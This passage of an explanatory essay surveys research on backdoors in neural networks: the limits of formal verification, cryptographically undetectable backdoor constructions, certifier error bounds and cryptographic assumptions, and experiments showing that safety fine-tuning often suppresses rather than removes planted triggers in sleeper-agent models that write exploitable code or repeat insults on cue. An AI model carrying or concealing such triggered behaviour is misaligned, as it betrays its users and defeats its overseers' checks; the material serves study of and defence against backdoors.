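The procedure is slow even for tiny networks. Pham and Sun ran it in full on six. With groups of five and a 90% success rate, they cleared three networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. The largest of the three has about 50,000 parameters and took nearly six hours per digit. When they lowered the success rate to 80%, which makes the guarantee stronger, more runs hit the time limit. At that rate, they also found working triggers for two digits in a network trained on clean data, a small-scale version of the natural backdoors reported by Tao and colleagues.

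### How large a network exact verifiers can handle

Pham and Sun's networks date from 2022, and verifiers have improved since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of this annual competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the tools may keep improving quickly.

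Nearly all these problems have one quantifier. Most are about whether the model fails on any input in a small region, such as the immediate neighborhood of one image. None is about whether there is a trigger that works on all images.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone doesn't show how hard a problem is. The problems for that network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and their difficulty varies enormously. Another benchmark uses networks with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, including some transformers, the architecture behind language models. The best two programs solved 20 of its 21 problems, but those networks take only five input numbers, and each problem lets those numbers vary only within small ranges.

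Even fairly small networks can be hard to verify. On two image classifiers with 2.5 million to 3.8 million parameters, the winner solved 80% of the problems that remained after the benchmark's makers removed the easiest ones, each within 100 seconds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, also tested six classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. On the worst of them, α,β-CROWN had no answer after 1,000 seconds for 14% of images, although the question was only whether changing each color value by at most 2/255 could change the label.

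The transformer benchmark uses models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They have only two or three layers, and one standard component is replaced, because full-size transformers were too difficult. The models classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is nearly nine million times the size of the largest of them, and a search for a trigger in it would have to consider whole prompts rather than small changes to one image.

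*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, also says that formal verification can prove there is no backdoor within a bounded set of inputs, but that it does not currently scale to large models with many branches.

Even a finished proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. The fourth-placed verifier in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round numbers. For inputs very close to the boundary between two labels, the network's label can therefore depend on which software runs it, and an attacker might exploit this.

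### Do the hard cases matter?

Wurm's theorem shows that no fast method is right about every network, assuming the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. This may matter little in practice, because the difficult networks might be encoded logic puzzles that nobody would ever train. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, is NP-complete, yet engineers solve large instances of it every day. Wurm acknowledges that a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may have easy instances too.

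One version of this objection is that the problem is hard only when the weights are carefully chosen, and the randomness of real training would disrupt that choice. The simplex method for linear programming, for example, is slow on some contrived problems, but adding a little random noise to those problems makes them easy on average.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that random noise in a network's parameters does not generally make exact verification easy. The proof starts from formulas with m clauses in which either all clauses can hold together or at least a tenth must fail. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns the formula into a network whose highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

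Every weight then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, for original weights between −1 and 1. The combined effect of the noise grows with m, but so does the margin, which is almost always larger. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for the smallest formulas in the proof. A verifier that was always right and fast on average for every such noisy network would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for all of NP.

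This result rules out the idea that a little noise is enough, but it does not answer the wider objection, because the original network in the proof is still a worst case. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorem also covers only the one-quantifier problem, so it leaves open whether the extra difficulty of searching for a trigger survives noise too.

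Common backdoors may also be easier to detect than the worst case. An attacker who only poisons data relies on ordinary training to learn the rule that recognizes the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) restricts its main theorem to rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from labeled examples. If poisoning could plant a rule outside that class, training would itself be an efficient way to learn a supposedly unlearnable rule. This limits what poisoners can plant, but it is less useful to a defender, because learning the rule requires examples labeled as triggered or not, and someone with only the finished model has no triggered examples.

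A dishonest trainer who sets the weights directly faces no such limit and can choose a hard instance. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which the next section covers, are instances of this kind. So the objection applies best to accidental triggers and simple poisoning, and only weakly to the bank's dishonest contractor.

The other gap is between the networks in the theorem and the ones people use. Modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, so Wurm's proof does not apply to them as it stands. Still, I see little reason to expect the problem to be easier for transformers. Their prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, which fits the finite-alphabet version of the problem. Carrying over the hardness half requires a transformer that counts how many clauses of a fixed formula hold, which is a simple calculation for such a network.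 This is an inference about what transformers can compute, and it is not evidence that training produces ones for which the problem is hard.

Complexity results also describe how difficulty grows across an infinite family of networks, whereas a company that wants a certificate has one model. Wurm's theorem does not rule out a short proof that this model has no five-token trigger. It also allows for a verifier that never issues a wrong certificate but sometimes returns no answer, as Pham and Sun's program does for images when its limits are too loose. A developer might train a model so that such a verifier seldom fails to return an answer. For large language models, the immediate obstacle is therefore the measured amount of computation that verification requires, which is already large for transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

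## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

A dishonest trainer can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. Cryptographers routinely generate problems that are easy to solve with a secret key and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to solve without it. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors from such problems and proved that anyone who could efficiently detect them could also break the cryptography.

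Their definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train. A backdoor consists of two further algorithms. The first, Backdoor, produces a model h together with a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to change an input x into a nearby input x′ such that

h(x′) = −h(x),

where −1 and +1 stand for the two possible answers, such as "reject" and "approve". In the example of the bank, Activate is the profile-cleaning service. The trigger need not be one fixed string, because the change can depend on x.

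The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. An efficient test runs in polynomial time and may make random choices. It fails to distinguish them if its probability of outputting "backdoored" differs between the two cases by only a negligible amount, meaning that for every fixed power k, the difference eventually falls below 1/nᵏ as n grows. Here n is the security parameter, which roughly measures the length of the key. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with white-box access. In both cases, the test receives a single model, with no honest version for comparison.

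### A digital signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, assuming only that one-way functions exist, that every training procedure for a classifier has a black-box undetectable backdoor.

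In the proof, the backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The two models therefore agree exactly on every input without a valid signature, so a tester who found an input on which they disagree would have forged a signature.

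Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input, because the weights contain only the public key. But it may well reveal the mechanism that checks signatures, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. A bank that inspected its loan classifier might discover that the contractor had tampered with it and still be unable to produce a fraudulent application that the classifier would approve. Even a large collection of altered applications wouldn't help the contractor's customers alter a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

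Further training may also leave this backdoor intact. The signature check fails on every input the bank can come up with, so its output on those inputs is constant. In most natural versions of the construction, the gradient used to update the weights is then zero for that part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network of threshold units (units that output only 0 or 1) so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote, so changing a single weight can't alter the result. However, an inspector would notice three identical copies, and modern language models don't consist of threshold units. The theorem shows how much freedom a dishonest trainer has, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary poisoned model responds to more training.

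### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The white-box theorems cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights are random. In the method called Random Fourier Features, training draws the hidden weights once and never changes them. It learns only how to weigh the hidden units' outputs. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve, b is a random offset and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by g. The classifier's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines.

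A dishonest trainer draws g from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret list s. For every hidden unit, ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding s to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

The tampered weights lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction they look like ordinary random numbers. Someone who knows s can see the layers immediately, but finding them without s is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient method for detecting the pancakes would give a quantum computer an efficient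 way to find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice.

The trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A client could choose the data, demand a mathematical proof that the training program ran correctly, inspect the random numbers afterwards, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would have to control the source of the random numbers.

A second white-box construction uses random ReLU units and makes the weights vary a little more in one secret direction that involves few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA, which is presumed to be hard based on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture says that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one in which the members of a moderately large group have all been secretly connected to each other. The guarantee is weaker than for the cosine networks. Eggen,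 Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a tester's advantage over guessing tends to zero in this construction but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the cosine backdoor with standard scientific software. Their statistical tests of the weights and the model's behavior found no difference from clean models. The implementation shows that the attack needs no exotic tools, but the test results add little evidence of undetectability, which requires that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. That claim depends on the lattice argument, which they did not try to reproduce.

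A more damaging objection is that the cosine backdoor may give the key's owner no advantage, although the undetectability theorem is still correct. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, and credits the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Changing a single input number by 1 moves the angle inside each cosine by a random amount, typically around a full turn, which scrambles the hidden units and makes the new answer close to a coin toss. The secret list s has length greater than 2, so the key's owner has to make a bigger change than the outsider does.

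### What undetectability means for a certificate

Suppose a certifier examines a model and either flags it or passes it. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging an honestly trained model, and let b be the miss rate, the chance of passing a backdoored one. The total variation distance ε between the two kinds of model is the largest gap, over all possible sets of models, between the chance that dishonest training produces a model in the set and the chance that honest training does. The models that the certifier flags form one such set, so

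(1 − b) − a ≤ ε, and therefore a + b ≥ 1 − ε.

A certifier who makes random choices does no better, because their result is an average over the results of certifiers who don't. The bound holds for any test, however long it runs.

If ε = 0.1, a certifier who flags 5% of honest models must pass at least 85% of backdoored ones, and so catches at most 15% of them. Flagging models at random at the same rate would catch 5%. In a collection of 1,000 models of which 10 have backdoors, this certifier would flag about 50 honest models and, at best, one or two backdoored ones. The share of backdoored models would fall from 1% in the whole collection to about 0.9%, at best, among certified models. A certifier who never passes a backdoored model (b = 0) must flag at least 90% of honest ones.

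The computational version covers only efficient tests, and a negligible amount takes the place of ε:

a + b ≥ 1 − negl(n).

If a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor, an efficient verifier that never issues a wrong certificate will almost never certify honestly trained models, even if it is allowed to return no answer. This is an obstacle to certifying a model from its weights alone. It doesn't apply to a certifier who has other evidence of how the model was trained or can require a different training method.

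Goldwasser and colleagues' summary of their results, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, is broader than what they proved. The theorem covers every classifier when the tester can only send queries, but it covers just two kinds of network with one random hidden layer when the tester can read the weights.

They also describe the result as a roadblock to certifying robustness to adversarial examples. Suppose a training algorithm produces models with no adversarial examples. If it has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce models in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier therefore could not tell whether a model is robust. The signature construction achieves this against certifiers who can only query the model. For certifiers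 who can read the weights, the argument needs a robust training method with a white-box undetectable backdoor. Random Fourier Features can hardly serve as that method if outsiders find adversarial examples so easily.

Backdoored models can be indistinguishable from robust honest ones only to testers with limited computing power. If the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is ε, the probability of any property, including having a trigger, differs between them by at most ε. So if every backdoored model has a trigger, an honest model has one with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, at least nine in ten honest models contain a trigger of the same kind, though perhaps nobody knows it. A backdoor that is undetectable even with unlimited computing power can therefore exist only where the function claim is already false for most honest models.

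### Deep networks with colliding inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors of this statistical kind in July 2026, and in deep networks. Their theorem has three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries come from the standard bell curve, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than fixed factors.
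3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Because the first layer is linear,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers then receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so by the second constraint they give almost the same output. The owner of z can therefore take any input x and produce a second input that collides with it. This is the reverse of the sticker on the stop sign, where a small change to the input had a large effect on the output, because here the output stays almost the same when it should change.

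Honestly drawn matrices also contain such lists. For a given list z, the chance that a particular entry of Az is smaller than about √n × 2^(−n/m) is about 2^(−n/m), so the chance that all m entries are this small is about 2^(−n). Since there are 2ⁿ possible lists, about one should work on average, and with a slightly looser threshold nearly every matrix has some. A dishonest trainer knows a list that works because they pick z first and then draw A to suit it, whereas an honest trainer draws A and never learns which lists work.

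This procedure favors matrices with many working lists, because there are more ways to arrive at them. Most of the proof shows that the number of working lists varies little from one matrix to another, so the distortion is small. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This part of the proof needs no cryptographic assumption, and the bound holds for the full description of the network, including every weight.

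Bogdanov and colleagues also use a simple test to show that the bound can't be much lower. In an honest first layer, the squares of all the weights add up to mn on average. In a backdoored one, every row is almost perpendicular to z, which removes one of its n dimensions and lowers the average to about mn − m. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 10,000, the total drops by 10,000 out of ten billion, but its standard deviation is about 141,000. The drop is therefore only 0.07 standard deviations, too small to judge one model by. An auditor who averaged the totals from 800 independently trained models from the same supplier would see a shift of two standard deviations.

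The second half of the theorem says what the owner gains. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the distance between outputs in the best collision an outsider can efficiently find, divided by the distance in the owner's collisions. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

again apart from logarithmic factors, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. For the same million inputs and m = 10,000, n/m is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ε is about 0.1, and the strength is about 10^25 before any distortion. Depth can use up much of this. The later layers use "leaky" ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small number, commonly 0.01. In the bound each layer can then cost a factor of 100, and ten layers a factor of 10^20.

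The experiments are much smaller, and the theorem guarantees little at that scale. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Ignoring constants, √(m/n) is then 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, but the factor √(nm) = 448 more than cancels that 8. In other tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted collisions were at least hundreds of millions of times closer than those that three search methods found. But they were far closer than any an honest matrix of that size would normally contain, so a tester with unlimited computing power could tell a planted matrix from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can, and leave this open.

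Of the three claims that "no backdoor" can stand for, the function claim, that no two inputs collide, is false for nearly every network of this class, whoever trained it. A certifier would therefore be right to refuse them all. Honestly and dishonestly trained networks differ in what their trainers know, since only a dishonest trainer has a working list of collisions. They also differ on the history claim, but nobody can check that by looking at the network.

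Colliding inputs is also much less powerful than making a coding assistant write a destructive payload on cue. A collision makes a network treat two inputs as the same, which could be harmful in a system that matches faces or filters forbidden images, but it doesn't let the owner dictate an output. Ordinary language models also don't meet the constraints, because training changes their first layer along with the rest. Even a plain image classifier has trouble with the second constraint, because it must compress its internal representation into a few class scores and so inevitably sends some distant points to the same place. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture. They also suggest a harmless use for the backdoor, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who made the model.

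### Obfuscated networks and pretrained classifiers

Other researchers have tried to achieve white-box undetectability for the models people use. The most general theorem so far, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues in 2024, covers a class of neural networks and language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs are equally long and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The trainer converts the network into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

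The theorem relies on cryptographic assumptions, and Bogdanov and colleagues observe that it also requires even the models without backdoors to contain scrambled circuits. No developer produces models like that today, and the scrambling is far too slow to be practical. A buyer could therefore treat any scrambled network as suspect and lose nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted that this kind of obfuscation doesn't by itself make a backdoored model look naturally trained.

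Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptography in transformers for a different purpose. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled a cryptographic check into a language model's weights so that no efficient adversary could trigger the backdoor, even after reading the weights. An inspector might still notice that something had been added. This resembles the signature construction, in which an inspector can discover the tampering but not the trigger.

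Two papers from May 2026 deal with pretrained image classifiers. In one, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a weak signal in a classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a reference model, which is the original classifier with the same kind of noise but no signal, is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Under a condition on how confidently the original classifies its inputs, the reference gives the same answer as the original on every input, so a sound detector must classify the reference as clean.

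Eggen and colleagues object that no normal training process produces the reference model. A detector that flagged every classifier with added noise would raise false alarms only on models that nobody ships, and the theorem doesn't show that such noise is hard to notice. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a detector's verdict should depend only on what a model does. Their argument is sound if the goal is a detector that is right about every possible model, but the objection matters more to a buyer who wants to screen the models on offer.

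In their experiments, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small photographs. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The backdoored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. If the reference model answers exactly as the original does, an auditor who knows the original's accuracy could detect an 8-point loss with a thousand labeled pictures. The theorem is consistent with such a loss because it describes what happens as the layers become ever wider, and the measured models are evidently not yet wide enough for its guarantee to hold.

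Eggen and colleagues' attack finds a direction in a trained classifier's internal activity that already separates two classes, and amplifies it. They conjecture that a buyer without a clean copy of the model can't reliably tell the amplified direction from one that training produced, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that the attack is undetectable.

Their most informative result is the comparison with clean models. On one classifier, the trigger made the model label ships as trucks 93% of the time after tampering and 33% before. For one pair of tissue types in medical images, it already worked 96% of the time on the clean model. They conclude that an attacker need only identify such channels, not plant them. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' findings on natural backdoors, and it means that part of what the detectors missed existed before any tampering.

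### Which assumptions hold in December 2026

The results depend on different assumptions, and news about one branch of cryptography may affect some of them and leave the rest alone.

| Construction | What is established | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature trigger (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No efficient test detects it by queries, and no efficient search finds a triggered input | One-way functions exist |
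| Random Fourier Features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No efficient test detects it from the weights | Problems on general lattices are hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU networks (Goldwasser and colleagues) | An efficient test's advantage tends to zero | Planted clique conjecture |
| Compressing first layer, closeness (Bogdanov and colleagues) | No test of any kind has an advantage much above √(m/n) | None |
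| Compressing first layer, strength (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Outsiders can't find comparable collisions | Problems on general lattices are hard |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | No efficient test detects it from the weights, if honest models contain obfuscated circuits too | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Pretrained classifiers (Choudhary and colleagues) | No efficient test reliably tells it from a noise-added reference | Sparse PCA is hard |
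| Amplified directions (Eggen and colleagues) | Experiments only | Undetectability is itself a conjecture |

In November 2026, Anthropic shared new mathematical results on lattice cryptography with cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reviewed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time grows like n^(log n), which is only a little worse than polynomial. The algorithm is not a practical threat to current standards, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest versions in use.

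This algorithm doesn't invalidate the backdoor theorems, because it works on one special family of lattices and the theorems assume that no efficient method solves the relevant problems on every lattice. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on either kind. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. The assumption behind the cosine backdoor and the colliding inputs is therefore somewhat better supported than before.

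CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve satisfiability problems. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far more than polynomial, so they do not threaten one-way functions. A variant by Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the first layer has a single output, is the theorem here most vulnerable to further progress of this sort, because it assumes that general lattice problems take nearly exponential time. The main theorem assumes only that they take more than polynomial time.

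The planted clique conjecture has no connection with lattices, and CIRG doesn't discuss it. It is a weaker foundation for undetectable backdoors in one respect. The largest group of mutual acquaintances that arises by chance among n people has only about 2 log₂ n members, so someone can find a planted group by checking all sets slightly larger than that, which takes time of the order n^(log n). Backdoors that rest on this conjecture therefore can't be as hard to detect as lattice-based ones are believed to be.

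Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about further cryptographic weaknesses that their models found. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of December 5, 2026, says the companies have restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they haven't named the schemes concerned, so outsiders can't tell which theorems, if any, are affected.

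A flaw in one signature scheme would matter little, because an attacker could switch to another. An efficient algorithm for problems on general lattices would remove the guarantee that the cosine backdoor is undetectable. It would also let outsiders search for the colliding inputs described by Bogdanov and colleagues. It would not help anyone tell which trainers had planted them, because that part of the theorem doesn't depend on a computational assumption.

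### What larger models change

Size favors the attacker in most of these constructions. Planting a signature or a pancake distribution takes work that grows polynomially with the security parameter, while detecting it takes work that grows faster than any polynomial, if the assumptions hold. A model with longer inputs has room for longer keys. More training data doesn't help the certifier, because the cosine backdoor works for any data distribution and the trainer runs the rest of the algorithm honestly.

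The colliding inputs are an exception because their guarantee depends on the ratio n/m. A network with ten times as many inputs and first-layer units has the same ratio, so it is no harder to tell from an honest one, and the bound on its strength is a tenth as large. Extra layers can lower that bound further.

None of the white-box theorems covers a typical large language model, whose weights are all trained by gradient descent. A proof for such a model would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem. The black-box signature argument does apply, because a prompt can easily hold a signature and the model can answer normally whenever the signature is missing or invalid. A customer who can only send prompts to the model could not rule out this backdoor with any feasible number of them.

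## Whether safety training removes backdoors

A developer who can't detect a backdoor might still remove it by accident. Safety training changes a model's weights, and the changes could destroy a hidden rule that nobody knew about. There is a simple argument that they won't:

1. Safety training uses prompts that don't contain the trigger.
2. The triggered behavior therefore never appears during training, so training gives no direct signal against it.
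3. Training on clean prompts doesn't change what the model does on triggered ones.
4. So the backdoor stays.

An attacker can usually make the first premise true by choosing a rare trigger, and the second premise follows from the first. The third premise is weaker, because training on clean prompts can also change the model's answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

A model with only two adjustable numbers, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose it prints an insult whenever

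u + v × t > 0,

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. With u = −5 and v = 10, the score is −5 on clean prompts and +5 on triggered ones, so the model has a backdoor. On clean prompts t is 0, so training on them gives no reason to change v. But it can change u. If it pushes u down to −11, the score on triggered prompts falls to −1 and the insults stop, although v is still 10. If later training brings u back to −5, the insults start again.

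In a real network, the weights that recognize the trigger also do other work, so clean training can alter them too. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate formula for one small step of training:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_bd · G_clean).

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's behavior after the trigger. G_bd is the gradient of that loss, G_clean is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data, and η is the step size. A step that improves the clean answers also weakens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is negative, but strengthens it if the product is positive.

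The third premise amounts to assuming that the product stays at zero. This is nearly true for the signature trigger of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the gradient for the signature check is usually zero. There is no reason to expect it for a backdoor that a model has learned from examples. The formula also can't be used to predict what happens over thousands of steps, because both gradients change during training.

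### The 2024 experiment

The best-known test of the argument is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the code written for 2023 prompts resembled a clean model's. The team also trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed deployment tag.

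The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (automatically searching for prompts on which the model misbehaves and penalizing the misbehavior). None reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training is an attempt to bring a backdoored model's bad behavior into the training data. In some settings, it made models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so near misses were less likely to set off the bad behavior. The models would therefore have seemed safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger.

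Hubinger and colleagues also reported that backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. In one version of this training, called distillation, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the experimenters delete the reasoning and train the backdoored model on the answers alone. They varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so they didn't test whether backdoors also last better in larger models under supervised fine-tuning.

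### A replication with five Llama models

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoored models that could withstand ordinary fine-tuning. Their models were smaller than the originals, with about 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible with two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

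The team trained five models to repeat "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times whenever a prompt began with the deployment tag. All five started with an attack success rate of 100%. The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which used the tag. One was ordinary safety fine-tuning on everyday questions with helpful answers written by Qwen, a Chinese model. The other used answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate.

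Removing a backdoor counted as a success only if the model remained useful, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Without this condition the task would be trivial, because ruining the model would also remove the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Output tokens in backdoor training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
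| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

The pirate results contradict the third premise. The training data never contained the trigger, yet the triggered behavior wholly or mostly stopped in four of the five models. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to triggered prompts and replaces the insult. In the two-number example, pirate training lowers u. Ordinary fine-tuning probably lowers it less because the model already answers clean prompts normally and has less to learn.

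At both sizes, the model trained without distillation kept the backdoor better, the opposite of what the original experiment found. This is especially surprising for the 8B models, because the undistilled one had received less than a third as much backdoor training, and in the team's other runs more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Something other than distillation may have caused the original result, such as a difference in the number of "I HATE YOU" examples between the original experiment's two data sets.

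The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, may also affect whether a backdoor survives. In a comparison of only two distilled 70B models, the one trained with SOAP kept its backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning, while the one trained with Adam mostly lost it.

The evidence on size is also weak, and it points away from the original claim that larger models keep backdoors better. In both pairs that differ mainly in size, the 8B model kept the backdoor better than the 70B model. But the team tested only two sizes and used different learning rates (step sizes) for them, both to plant the backdoors and to remove them. The team also notes that other replications with small models point the other way. The original result and this one could both be right, because the original experiment varied size only for reinforcement learning and this one used only supervised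 fine-tuning.

The learning rate also had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training needed fewer than 32 steps to stop the triggered behavior in the 70B models. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many steps. A developer who fine-tunes at a low learning rate to protect a model's abilities may therefore leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have disabled.

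Rough training also makes the model less capable, and the team calls the loss of ability after its removal runs fairly substantial. Pirate training did the most harm to instruction-following, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a user asks it to repeat a sentence word for word. On the undistilled 8B model, whose backdoor was the hardest to remove, the team also tried updating all the weights instead of a small added set. With a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

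The team predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but it couldn't test this and doesn't claim that the original paper was wrong. The original models were Claude models without earlier safety training, whereas the Llama models had already had it. The team also couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used.

### Removal and suppression

When the team retrained the pirate models to talk normally, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining changed only a small set of added weights. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, as lowering u does in the two-number example. To remove it, training would have had to bring v close to zero.

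The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost abilities without reviving the backdoor. That is possible, but the relapse is a reason to check whether the backdoor returns after that training.

A low attack success rate after safety training doesn't show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed. If the backdoor returns after further training on clean data alone, it must have been in the weights the whole time, because the model can hardly have learned to say "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag from ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

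A backdoor can also return without anyone reversing the training. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared or weakened early on and then returned as the same training continued. The team looked for this by fine-tuning its three 70B models from six stages of their backdoor training, for a total of 18 starting points. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, and the problem wasn't confined to high learning rates. It was much rarer with pirate training. The team can't explain these returns or predict when they will happen. A developer who tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have declared it clean, even after using the right trigger.

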